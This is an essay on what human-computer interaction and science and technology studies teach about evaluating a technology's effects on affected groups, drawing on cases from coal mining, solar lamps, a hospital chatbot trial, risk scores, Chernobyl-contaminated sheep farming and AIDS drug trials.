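# What human-computer interaction and science and technology studies teach about evaluating a technology's effects on the people it affects

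## What do the two fields study, and what does it mean to evaluate a technology for the people it affects?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use technology and how to design technology that they can use well. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how technologies and societies shape each other. An organisation deciding whether to put an AI system into use can learn from both, because each field offers ways to find consequences that the designers missed, including those for people who never use the system. An affected group is any group of people whose lives a technology changes, so it can include these non-users.

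HCI took shape around 1980, as computers reached office workers with no training in programming. Many of its first researchers were psychologists, who asked whether people could do their jobs with a given machine and where they went wrong. The field's evidence comes mostly from user studies, in which researchers watch people do a task, time them, count their errors and interview them afterwards. The approach now has an international standard. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, quote the standard's definition of human-centred design, which makes systems usable by "focusing on the users, their needs and requirements" and aims to counteract harm to health and safety. They want evaluators to consider indirect users too, who are affected by a system without operating it.

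STS grew out of the sociology, history and philosophy of science in the 1960s and 1970s, when nuclear power and pesticides were in public dispute. Its researchers ask why a technology took the form it did, who had a say in that, and who bears the consequences. They spend months in laboratories and workplaces, read archives and reconstruct controversies. They usually produce an account of how something happened in one place, which explains the causes in detail but is hard to generalise.

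STS scholars also study measurement tools. The usual tool in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score a system without anyone using it. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that benchmarks shape what a model appears to be, and that many treat it as a predictor isolated from the people and institutions around it.

### Coal mining and the sociotechnical system

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules and settings through which it has its effects. The idea came from British coal mines. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) is a first-hand account of how it arose in 1949 at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for social research. Post-war reconstruction depended on cheap coal, but output in the newly nationalised mines had not kept pace with mechanisation. Miners were leaving for the factories, and absence among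 those who stayed averaged 20%.

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners handled the whole cycle of work themselves. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, a large workforce mined a long face of coal, with each man doing a single task and supervisors coordinating the work. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on a new seam also used machinery, but worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. They had low absence, few accidents and high productivity. *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) was the first of the institute's analyses to be published.

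*Alternative Work Organizations*, a later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, measured the difference by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the other, called composite, 41 men rotated among tasks and shifts and split their pay equally. Absence was 20.0% of possible shifts on the conventional face and 8.2% on the composite one. With an allowance for its poorer haulage, the conventional face produced 78% of its estimated potential, compared with 95% for the composite face.

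The researchers could also see why. A quarter of all working time on the conventional face went on extra work that one group had created for another. The men who shovelled coal onto the conveyor left 11% of it behind on average, and the next shift was paid extra to clear it, so nobody had much reason to object. Managers had recommended this face as a "very normal" one, but when they saw the results they first tried to explain them away as a special case.

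This comparison covers a single pair of coal faces, and Trist and colleagues claimed to have established only the direction of the difference, not its size. Pay differed along with the organisation of work, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The second comparison partly separates them, because it used two adjacent composite faces with the same technology and pay agreement. The face where men rotated more freely had 8% absence, against 10% on the other, and recovered 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. That gap is far smaller than in the first comparison, but the difference in organisation was smaller too. Pay may well account for part of the first result.

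The main lesson for evaluation holds despite these doubts. A test of the coal-cutting machine alone would have given the same result for both of the first two faces. Trist concluded that output and job satisfaction depend on how well the equipment and the social arrangements fit each other, which nobody can judge from the equipment alone. A good fit also doesn't last by itself. According to Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, the miners kept their autonomy through new pay systems and new machines, and lost it only when full automation arrived with surveillance of the work.

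The mining research looked mainly at workers. Trist wanted studies at the level of the work group, the whole organisation and society, but the fieldwork began with the work group. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) notes that methods in this tradition still centre largely on the wellbeing of people who are part of the system. Affected groups outside the system need a wider kind of evaluation.

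### Three things an evaluation can judge

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) defines evaluation as "measuring AI system performance or impact". Someone must then compare the measurement with a standard of what is good or safe enough, which requires a value judgment even if the measurement did not. The paper distinguishes three levels of evaluation. A capability evaluation tests the system alone, for example by checking whether its answers are true. A human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe its false answers and which people do. A systemic impact evaluation examines the effects on surrounding institutions and on society, such as a loss of trust in news. Most of the generative AI safety evaluations the paper surveyed in October 2023 were at the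 first level, and few were at the other two.

Field experiments have since begun to supply the missing kinds of evidence, and one can be followed through all three levels. For *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, where a consultation lasts about nine minutes. For a month in mid-2025, half the patients who booked online with certain doctors received a link to a chatbot that discussed their symptoms before the visit. A separate group of doctors saw no patients with access to the chatbot.

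**The system alone.** The chatbot was much more cautious about drugs than about diagnostic tests. Replies that mentioned antibiotics included a caution 87.6% of the time, while replies that mentioned a test recommended it without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers then gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six showed the same pattern, but they recommended medication without caution in 10% to 56% of mentions, depending on the model. (The upper figure is partly due to one model's habit of writing that "the doctor may prescribe" something.) Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability. That explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test motives. Evaluating the system alone also doesn't show whether a patient or a doctor acted on the advice.

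Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access, and those who used it were more often young, male and employed. Among users who answered a survey, 84% called it very helpful. Yet only 84.5% of patients with access said they would follow their doctor's advice in full, compared with about 90% of those without access. Only 13% of patients responded to the survey, and the response rate was lower among those with access, so the survey figures are less reliable than the hospital's own records.

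Those records show that offering patients a chatbot changed what doctors did. The share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change detectably. Patients without access who saw the same doctors got the same treatment as patients of doctors outside the experiment, which suggests that the doctors did not treat their other patients differently. But patients had used the chatbot before only about one in twelve of those doctors' visits, so the result is weak evidence about a hospital where most patients consult one. It is also unclear whether patients benefited. Doctors in China overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary, but others may have been medically appropriate.

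A trial by Google researchers suggests caution about letting a careful judgement at one level stand in for a judgement at the next. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 American adults prepare for medical appointments with one of several chatbots. Clinicians rated the quality of a sample of the conversations, and patients rated how prepared they felt. On average, both groups favoured the chatbots with a structured routine over a plainer one, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly. The researchers were testing for a correlation of at least moderate strength, so a weaker link remains possible. The trial excluded people with known mental health disorders, people with sexually transmitted infections and pregnant women, so neither set of ratings covers them.

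### What counts as harm

To look beyond average performance, an evaluator needs some idea of what to look for. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 papers and reports and sorted the harms they described into five categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the subordinate standing of a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns Black women disproportionately often |
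| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities, resources or information from a marginalised group | Recruitment software ranks men's résumés above other people's |
| Quality-of-service | A system fails more often for some groups than for others | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | A controlling former partner connects to a woman's car through its app |
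| Social-system | The development or use of systems damages society at large | Automated accounts create an illusion of mass agreement and sway votes |

One failure can belong to several of these categories. A speech recogniser that mishears an applicant in a recorded job interview provides poor service, and the applicant may then be denied the job because of it. Allocative and quality-of-service harms also involve a comparison between groups, so a single average can hide them. Finding them requires disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group.

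Real findings can be harder to classify than the table suggests. In Sichuan, the chatbot's users were disproportionately young, male and employed, and Chen and colleagues warn that such tools could widen existing gaps in health. That would be a social-system harm, but only if using the chatbot is good for patients, and their results don't settle whether it is. If the extra tests and missing prescriptions did more harm than good, the older and poorer patients who ignored the link were better off.

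Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that they drew their list mainly from academic work with a largely Eurocentric outlook and did not survey the writing of community advocates, so it may omit harms familiar to an affected group. They also worry that a ready-made taxonomy can limit the harms its users think of.

### Why the time before adoption matters

Before adoption, an organisation can still decline the system, choose another, or change the terms on which people will use it. Some of these changes take little effort. The chatbots that Tan and colleagues compared used the same model and interface, and differed only in the written instructions that governed their replies. 73.8% of patients felt prepared for their visit with the structured instructions, compared with 57.0% with the minimal ones. The hospital in Sichuan could also have picked a model that handled medication differently if anyone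 had compared the models first. At this stage, the organisation can also still decide who will be offered the system. The experiment recruited through online booking, so it left out walk-in patients, who account for about a third of the hospital's outpatient visits.

Once a system is in use, people build routines, contracts and pay around it, so changing it means changing those too. Management and the union negotiated for a year to introduce composite working in the Durham coal mines, and Trist and colleagues thought the talks might easily have collapsed without support from higher management.

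A system is easiest to change early, when its wider effects are hardest to know. Benchmark scores are available from the start, but Choong and colleagues observe that systems often perform worse in real use than in the laboratory. They suspect that unrealistic test scenarios are part of the reason. Researchers can run user studies on a prototype, and for systemic effects, Weidinger and colleagues point to forecasts and experience with comparable technologies.

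An organisation can also run a limited trial, which it can end, though some effects may outlast the trial. After the Sichuan experiment stopped, the doctors who had taken part prescribed and tested just as their colleagues did. But three to six months later, visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a diagnostic test, a marginally statistically significant difference.

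## Why do designers fail to foresee harms to some groups?

Designers have to guess who will use a system, what those people will know and where they will be, because a system has few users or none before it is adopted. STS researchers have traced what happened to these guesses once the systems were in use. Some designers did not know that a group would have trouble with their product, while others knew but went ahead because the group was small, someone else was paying, or another goal came first.

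### A solar lamp that users could not repair

A script is the set of assumptions about users and settings that designers build into a technology. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich proposed the term in an essay in *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992). A simple tool's script is easy to see. The two-handled Angolan hoe, for example, suits women who carry children on their backs. A more complicated product's script is easier to find when the product reaches people its designers did not have in mind, so Akrich studied equipment that had moved from France to poorer countries.

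Her best-known case is a solar lighting kit with a panel, a battery and a lamp. A government agency promoted it to provide light in developing countries and to create a market for French makers of solar cells. The designers wanted a kit that would work under all circumstances. They used direct current because converting it would have consumed much of the power, and they kept the wires short to avoid losses. They chose watertight batteries and non-standard plugs, and left out a separate switch, to stop people from interfering with the circuit.

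Akrich found that people in Africa could not easily fit the lighting kit to the size of their rooms. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right lamps or batteries. The contractor who installed the kits forbade users to call a local electrician, who might reverse the direct-current connections, and promised to visit twice a year instead.

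Nobody set out to exclude these users, but the designers' clients were the agency that donated the kits and the government that received them, and neither would have to replace a lamp. Akrich admits that the plugs and batteries had not seemed important to her before she left Paris. If a sociologist looking for hidden assumptions overlooked these details, other experts reviewing the plans might well have overlooked them too.

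Users can sometimes get round the script that designers build into a device. Solar installations in French Polynesia had a regulator that cut off the current when the battery ran low. Customers phoned the electrician whenever this happened during a television programme. The electrician grew tired of evening repairs and fitted a fuse that bypassed the regulator. A handful of field cases like these can explain how designers exclude people, but not how often.

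### Usability trials without outside users

User testing should catch such mistakes, but only if the testers find the right users. For an essay in *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991), the sociologist Steve Woolgar spent 18 months in a British company that made microcomputers, mainly for education. He worked as an assistant project manager on a new range and took part in its usability trials, in which people tried to set up and use the machine with only its manuals for help.

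The company hoped to sell the machine to schools, universities, businesses and government. One employee said the trick was to find where their needs overlapped. The organisers needed novices for the trials, but the product was secret, so they decided against recruiting students from a nearby college. They ended up with six people who already worked at the company: two night-shift workers from manufacturing, a technical writer, the head of the section that ran the trials, a psychologist on a temporary placement, and Woolgar. When Woolgar first volunteered, a colleague rebuked him, saying that nobody inside the company could see things the way users did.

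The testers therefore had to coach their subjects to act as users. They told one that a buyer would know which programs were on the machine, and another to carry on "as if you were doing it normally". Woolgar calls this configuring the user, which means defining who the user is and limiting what that user can do. The company was judging its machine partly by how it worked for a user the company had imagined.

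The trials still found faults. One subject, Ruth, called herself "extremely thick" when she could not plug in a printer. The testers then realised that they had given her a cable from an earlier range, which did not fit. When another subject misunderstood a diagram, a writer redrew it. But nobody wrote up the results for the designers, and some people on the engineering side doubted that users' opinions were much of a guide, because users know only what is already on sale. That is a fair objection to asking users about new features, but it does not apply to finding faults such as the wrong cable.

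Later researchers thought Woolgar had overstated the company's power over its users. Mackay, Carne and colleagues, in *Reconfiguring the user*, observed software projects with heavy user involvement and argued that users interpret a product as actively as its producers shape it. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams cite the essay as a reason for STS scholars to link studies together instead of relying on single "snap shot" ones. Woolgar found it hard to tell how much the trials had changed the final product. His finding about the choice of test subjects is more solid, and an AI company that tests a confidential model on its own staff faces the same problem.

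### Designers who take themselves as the typical user

When designers don't study users, the easiest person to consult is themselves. STS scholars call relying on oneself in this way the "I-methodology". Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn's *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam* traces it in a public computer network that opened in January 1994. The founders wanted to draw citizens into local politics and make the internet available to everyone. They arranged the network as a city, with a post office for email and a town hall for local information. They also offered free accounts and put public terminals around Amsterdam, including one in an old people's home.

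A survey that April found that only 9% of users were women. The network did reach beyond the usual enthusiasts, since a third of users had little or no experience of computer networks.

Rommes and colleagues interviewed the designers and found that they drew on their own tastes. The team started with an easy menu program from the United States, but wanted to offer everything the internet could do, so the main programmer added about six other packages. The same key then did different things in different parts of the city. The programmer had learned by trial and error, found it exciting, and wanted users to have the same experience. The manual's writer taught himself the system and wrote down what he had learned. He promised that the basics were easy for anyone "who has worked with a computer before", but by then not all users had.

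The interviews are good evidence about how the designers worked, but weaker evidence about why so few women joined. Men in the Netherlands were more likely than women to own a computer, and that alone might explain much of the gap. The public terminals should have made owning a computer matter less, yet the designers said that the typical person at a terminal was a man of about twenty. This suggests that access to equipment was not the whole explanation, though the designers were only giving their impression and nobody had counted the users.

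*Configuring the User as Everybody* (Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, 2004) examined two online platforms of the early 1990s that were intended for everybody. This aim may have made harms harder to foresee, because it spared designers from deciding what skills to expect of users. Designers also find it hard to notice when they are using themselves as the model for users. Savolainen and Hyysalo observe that developers usually recognise only the explicit pictures of users that they work with, such as personas (invented profiles of typical users), while many unstated ones also influence the design.

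### Standards and the people they do not fit

Designers can also know that a product will suit some people badly but have little reason to change it. In the same collection that Law edited, the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star illustrated this with her own allergy to onions. She once ordered a McDonald's hamburger without onions and waited 45 minutes while other customers got their food at once. After much the same thing happened some months later, she ordered what everyone else did and scraped the onions off with an extra plastic knife.

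Star argues that a standard saves time for the restaurant and most of its customers but demands extra time and attention from the few it does not fit. McDonald's added salad bars once dieters became a large enough market, but people with onion allergies were too few to prompt a change. Star accepted that nobody can do without standards, and she did not think people with onion allergies should get their own menu. She wanted researchers to start their analysis with the people a standard does not fit, because the effort that keeps it running is easiest to see in their cases.

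Once Star started scraping off the onions herself, her order looked like any other, so the company could not see the problem. Similarly, a person who repeats each sentence until a speech recogniser gets it right may appear in the usage figures as a frequent user. Few complaints and strong sales are therefore poor evidence that a product suits everyone.

### Groups that nobody heard

STS researchers can make the same mistake as designers. Pinch and Bijker's *The social construction of facts and artefacts* founded an approach that explains a technology's form through its "relevant social groups". They define such a group as people who "share the same set of meanings" for an object (quoted in Klein and Kleinman, *The Social Construction of Technology*). The standard example is the bicycle. Young athletic men liked the high-wheeled model of the 1870s for its speed and daring, while others thought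 it dangerous. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* recounts how the modern design took shape over nineteen years, as low wheels and air tyres addressed the safety worries of women and elderly men.

According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a researcher finds the relevant groups by looking for people who mention the object in the same way. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected to this approach in a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He asked who decides which groups are relevant, and what happens to groups that will feel the effects but have no voice, or that others have deliberately excluded from the discussion. A researcher who looks only for people who left a record of their views will leave silenced groups out of the history.

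The bicycle case partly answers Winner's worry about silent groups. Its relevant groups include women, whom convention discouraged from riding the high-wheeler, and "anti-cyclists", who wanted nothing to do with it, so the method can include people who don't use a technology. But neither group was silent in the way that worried him. The anti-cyclists were vocal, and one set of university lecture notes, *The Social Construction*, attributes parts of the modern bicycle to women's perceived influence as a market. Klein and Kleinman respond by asking for more attention to social structure, because the approach concentrates on what groups do and can neglect why some of them are able to do it.

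An account of power can help a historian explain why a group is missing from the record, but an evaluator still has to think of the group, find its members and ask them how the technology affects them. I would not expect a list of stakeholders drawn from past complaints, consultations or market research to include people who took part in none of them.

### Robert Moses's bridges

Winner also gave the most famous example of harm built into a structure, though its later history shows the risk of finding such harm too easily. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's road and park building for decades, supposedly had them built too low for buses. This would have made it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who often relied on buses, to reach Jones Beach, the public park Moses had created. Winner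 took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on the recollections of a close associate.

Bernward Joerges, a German sociologist, disputed the story about Moses's bridges in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). Buses and other commercial vehicles were already banned from the parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them off, and low bridges were common on such roads. People could also reach the beach by other routes. In the same year, Woolgar and Geoff Cooper cited a timetable for buses to Jones Beach in *Do Artefacts Have Ambivalence?* and treated the story as an urban legend of their own field.

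In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella found that the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were lower than those on other parkways of the period. This makes it more plausible that Moses wanted them low, but it does not show that the bridges kept anyone from the beach.

A historian can easily measure the height of a bridge, but needs documents or testimony to establish why Moses chose it, and records of who travelled to the beach and who gave up to establish its effect. Winner's readers often accepted the claims about motive and effect because the claim about height was sound. Akrich's related reservation about Winner's essay was that even where a technology has plain political implications, its promoters must still persuade people to take on the roles planned for them.

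Likewise, a biased AI training set is evidence of a possible harm, but an evaluator still has to find out whether the system's output changed how anyone was treated. The evaluator does not need to prove bad intent, since the makers of the lighting kit had none and their users were still left without light.

### What machine-learning teams leave out

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues applied STS to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Computer scientists simplify a problem by abstraction, treating part of it as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The paper describes five "traps" people fall into when what they ignore matters to fairness.

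| Trap | What the designers overlook |
|---|---|
| Framing | The people and institutions that turn a system's output into a result |
| Portability | Differences between the setting they designed for and the one where someone reuses the system |
| Formalism | The parts of an idea such as fairness that no formula captures |
| Ripple effect | Changes in people's behaviour and values once the system arrives |
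| Solutionism | The possibility that the best remedy is not a technology |

The framing trap is easiest to see in criminal justice, the paper's own subject. Some American courts use a score to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. The score's developers train a model on records of past defendants and their outcomes, then check that its error rates are similar for different racial groups. They may then call the model fair without having considered the judge, who decides whether to release each defendant.

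In an invented example, a score recommends release for 60 of the 100 defendants in each of two groups and is equally accurate for both. The judge follows 90% of the release recommendations for the first group and 60% for the second, and releases nobody else. As a result, 54 people in the first group go home, compared with 36 in the second. The developers' test of the score would show no difference between the groups, and a more accurate model would not remove the gap in releases.

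In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The economist Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. To notice this, an evaluator has to study the score and the judge together, which includes collecting data on what the judge does.

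A team that has framed its problem well can still fall into other traps, such as missing a ripple effect. The hospital chatbot in Sichuan advised patients, but it also changed what their doctors prescribed.

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had begun to ask authors for a statement about how others might misuse their work and what would happen if it failed. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) argue in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that researchers were poorly prepared to write one. The field mostly recognised harms of allocation and representation, and returned to a few examples that suited an algorithmic fix. These examples left out many of the people a system might affect, including non-users, and the ways in which its features give them more or less control over what it does to them.

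This argument about the literature doesn't measure how often researchers overlook a harm, but it does identify a likely cause. People who learn about harm from a few standard cases will look for similar cases, and a problem with no technical fix is easy to leave out.

### Workers who see a harm but cannot stop it

HCI researchers have responded with many tools that prompt designers to think about values and possible harms. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) argues that these tools assume designers are free to act on what they find. He describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large enterprise software company. In 2018, she said that a client wanted help with its installation of the company's software, and that she and her co-workers had learned the client was taking part in harming migrant families at international borders.

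Francine and a colleague drafted a letter of objection, and her immediate manager was supportive. A senior executive replied, in essence, "do your job", since otherwise anyone might refuse work because of their personal values. The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client, so Francine did not have to do the work herself, but nothing changed for the families.

Wong offers her single account as an illustration. He also cites earlier research on technology workers, which found that business priorities, weak organisational support and unequal power hinder people who raise concerns. If that is typical, counting the harms a team can name will overstate how many it prevents.

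### Would more diverse teams foresee more?

A common proposal is to hire designers from a wider range of groups. Amsterdam's Digital City is a useful test because, unlike many technology projects, it had a woman, Marleen Stikker, as its founder and leader. She started it partly because the existing networks she had visited were full of "boys, mostly science students". Its planning group had four women and about fifteen men. Rommes and colleagues found that Stikker's contacts brought in a more varied group than usual, and that several of the women continued working with computer networks.

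Even so, the team paid no extra attention to women as users. Men did most of the programming. Everyone involved was already fascinated by the new technology, unlike most of the people they hoped to attract. A woman who moderated discussions soon adopted the existing online conventions. The team included both men and women, but they had similar experience with computers, and differences in experience probably mattered most for the interface.

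One project cannot show what diverse teams do in general, and this project's team was still mostly male. But the project suggests that hiring helps most when the new colleague already has the missing knowledge and has a say in the decision. Someone who had lived outside an African capital could have told the makers of the lighting kit which batteries local shops sold. Relevant knowledge that people gain from their work or lives, without formal credentials, is called lay expertise.

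The same colleague would have found it harder to prevent the non-standard plugs. The designers chose them to protect the kit from its users, and the clients wanted a kit that nobody could break, so a different team with the same clients might have chosen them again. Different hiring would not have changed how few McDonald's customers are allergic to onions, and Francine's company already employed people who objected.

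New colleagues also become insiders. The colleague who rebuked Woolgar thought that people who worked for the company could not see its machines as an outsider would, and she would presumably have said the same of anyone it hired to represent users. A team can slow this down by periodically bringing in new people, but even they will know only some of the groups that a widely used system affects. If a harm depends on how judges or doctors respond to a system, the team has to study the judges and doctors, whoever its own members are.

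## What do affected people know that experts do not?

Experts easily overlook lay expertise because it is uncertified and often unwritten. The standard case in STS concerns hill farmers in Cumbria, north-west England, who had to deal with government scientists after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated their sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed them in depth for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). The farmers were right about several things that the scientists got wrong, but only half right about others, so the case is also evidence of how far lay expertise extends.

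### A three-week ban on selling sheep

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto Britain's uplands. Officials at first dismissed the effects as negligible. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that on 13 May the agriculture ministry found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, expecting the ban to last three weeks.

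That forecast had a reasonable basis. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days, so in three weeks even a lamb at three times the limit would fall below it. But the concentration falls this fast only if the lamb stops taking in caesium with its grass. The scientists believed that the soil would bind the caesium, as they had observed in lowland clay. The hills are mostly acid peat, where caesium stays chemically mobile, so roots drew it up into new grass and the sheep ate it again. Researchers had studied erosion in peat and how deep substances sink into it, but not whether plants could still absorb caesium from it. The mistake went unrecognised for about two years.

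On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. Hill farmers depend on selling their lambs in late summer and autumn, before the animals eat what little grass the valleys have. From August they could sell contaminated sheep marked with paint, but the price of marked sheep collapsed. Many lowland farmers bought them, waited for the caesium to clear and resold them at a large profit. The scientists advised hill farmers to wait before selling, saying that caesium levels would soon fall. Farmers who followed this advice had to feed the extra animals, and they lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

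According to Nisbet, the restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the British flock. Wynne gives a lower figure of over 4,000 farms. By 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by around 90%, but it hardly changed over the next ten years. The government lifted the restrictions on the last farms on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after it announced a three-week ban.

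### What the scientists missed

The scientists also missed ordinary farming knowledge. They tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep it out of the grass. They spread different amounts on several plots, fenced sheep into each one, and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming the open fells (high moorland) would lose condition behind fences. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. They also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which one farmer said would "be reduced to a desert in days".

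Farmers also learned how much judgement went into the official measurements, because scientists took many of them on the farmers' land. Readings varied over short distances, while the restrictions treated whole areas alike. When farmers asked how much caesium had been on the fells before Chernobyl, the ministry sent them figures from after the accident, and then older figures from the coast. Nobody had measured the fells before the accident. Testing the sheep was also difficult. The tester had to hold a radiation counter against each animal's backside, and one farmer said that sheep "do jump about a bit". The same farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, and the tester measured them again and got the number down to three.

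This was a reasonable doubt, and the authorities could check it. In 1989 monitoring teams measured more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses that took sheep from the restricted areas, and found none above the limit. The live readings may have been rough, but contaminated meat was not getting through.

The farmers also judged the scientists by their record. The worst of the lasting contamination lay in a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast. In 1957 a reactor there had caught fire and spread caesium over much of the same land, and the authorities had kept a lot about the fire secret. When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted that the new contamination came from Chernobyl, many talked about the fire. He first thought they had not answered his question, but then realised they were explaining why they didn't believe the people who had told them it was Chernobyl.

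The scientists said that the caesium in the samples came from Chernobyl, not Sellafield, because of the ratio of two isotopes. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material contains about ten times as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained only about twice as much. The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire at Sellafield. Both the scientists who had ruled out Sellafield and the farmers who put all the blame on it were wrong. The experts' record gave farmers good reason to ask for more evidence, but they could not use it to work out where the caesium came from.

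### The deficit model

When people reject expert advice, scientists and officials often conclude that the public has not understood it. STS scholars call this the deficit model, because it attributes disagreement to the public's lack of knowledge. Wynne saw the same worry about public understanding behind a 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. If the model is right, the remedy is to explain the science better.

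A clearer explanation of how clay binds caesium would have done little good in Cumbria, because the farmers' soil was different. The farmers also disliked how certain the scientists sounded, since hill farming had taught them to expect surprises. Nisbet reports that scientists from a nearby ecology institute, who were open about what they did not know, won a good deal of trust, which the ministry never did.

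The deficit model can also lead researchers to misread what people tell them. Many farmers suspected Sellafield but would not say so in public, because their relatives and neighbours worked there. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), Wynne describes a farmer whose brother worked at the plant. Many of the farmer's farming contacts believed the plant was to blame, but believing it himself would have set him against people he valued. Wynne thought an attitude survey would have recorded people like him as "don't knows".

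Wynne's evidence is limited because he quotes farmers at length but doesn't count how many held each view, and because he interviewed them after the forecasts had failed, when distrust was easiest to justify. Some people elsewhere do reject good advice because they have misunderstood it, but Wynne's later article gives a reason to be careful with that explanation. If officials define a dispute as only about risk, and experts have already assessed the risk, anyone who still objects will seem to have misunderstood. But they may be worried about something else, such as who controls the technology.

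### AIDS activists who learned the science

Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, American AIDS activists managed to get scientists to redesign a trial, partly by learning the scientists' subject. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines the campaign they began in the mid-1980s over clinical trials of AIDS drugs.

Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they excluded patients whose test results fell outside a set range or who had taken certain other drugs. Terry Sutton hoped that a drug being tested in one trial would save his sight, but the researchers turned him down because he had already taken another drug for the same infection. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial. Activists argued that such rules were cruel and spoiled the data. Some trials could not find enough patients, and in others people lied to get in or secretly took other medicines.

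The activists got a hearing partly through demonstrations of more than 1,000 people outside two federal health agencies, but they needed technical knowledge to make use of that hearing. Mark Harrington, a film scriptwriter, stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for his fellow activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for a talk as inaccurate as Harrington's first one to researchers, but he later regarded Harrington as an important contributor.

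The activists also took sides in an existing debate among experts. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor of medicine, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients to get a clean comparison, with "pragmatic" trials, which accept the mixed patients that doctors actually treat. Activists pressed for pragmatic trials. Researchers then widened the entry criteria, recruited more diverse patients and let them take other medicines during a trial. Activists also became full voting members of the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug development.

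Epstein's study is strong evidence that patients and their allies changed how researchers ran trials. It does not measure whether the new trials gave better answers. Some leading activists later moved back towards the fastidious view, as doubts grew about the benefits of the existing drugs. The activists were also not typical patients, and one said she had only ever represented activists, not people with AIDS. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and they grew apart from the rest of their movement as they learned the science.

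### How far does experience make someone an expert?

By 2002 many STS scholars wanted the public to have a larger part in technical decisions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) agreed that certified scientists should not decide alone, but objected that nobody had said how far participation should extend. They disliked the term "lay expertise" because a layperson is by definition not an expert and because the term suggests that anybody might be one. They argued that experience alone does not make someone an expert, since a person can spend years lying in bed without gaining any skill from it. In their view, the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates, and such people belong to small specialist groups.

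Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to add to the work of a field. Someone with interactional expertise can hold an informed conversation with the people who do that work, but could not do it. Collins and Evans had reached the second level in some of the sciences they studied as sociologists.

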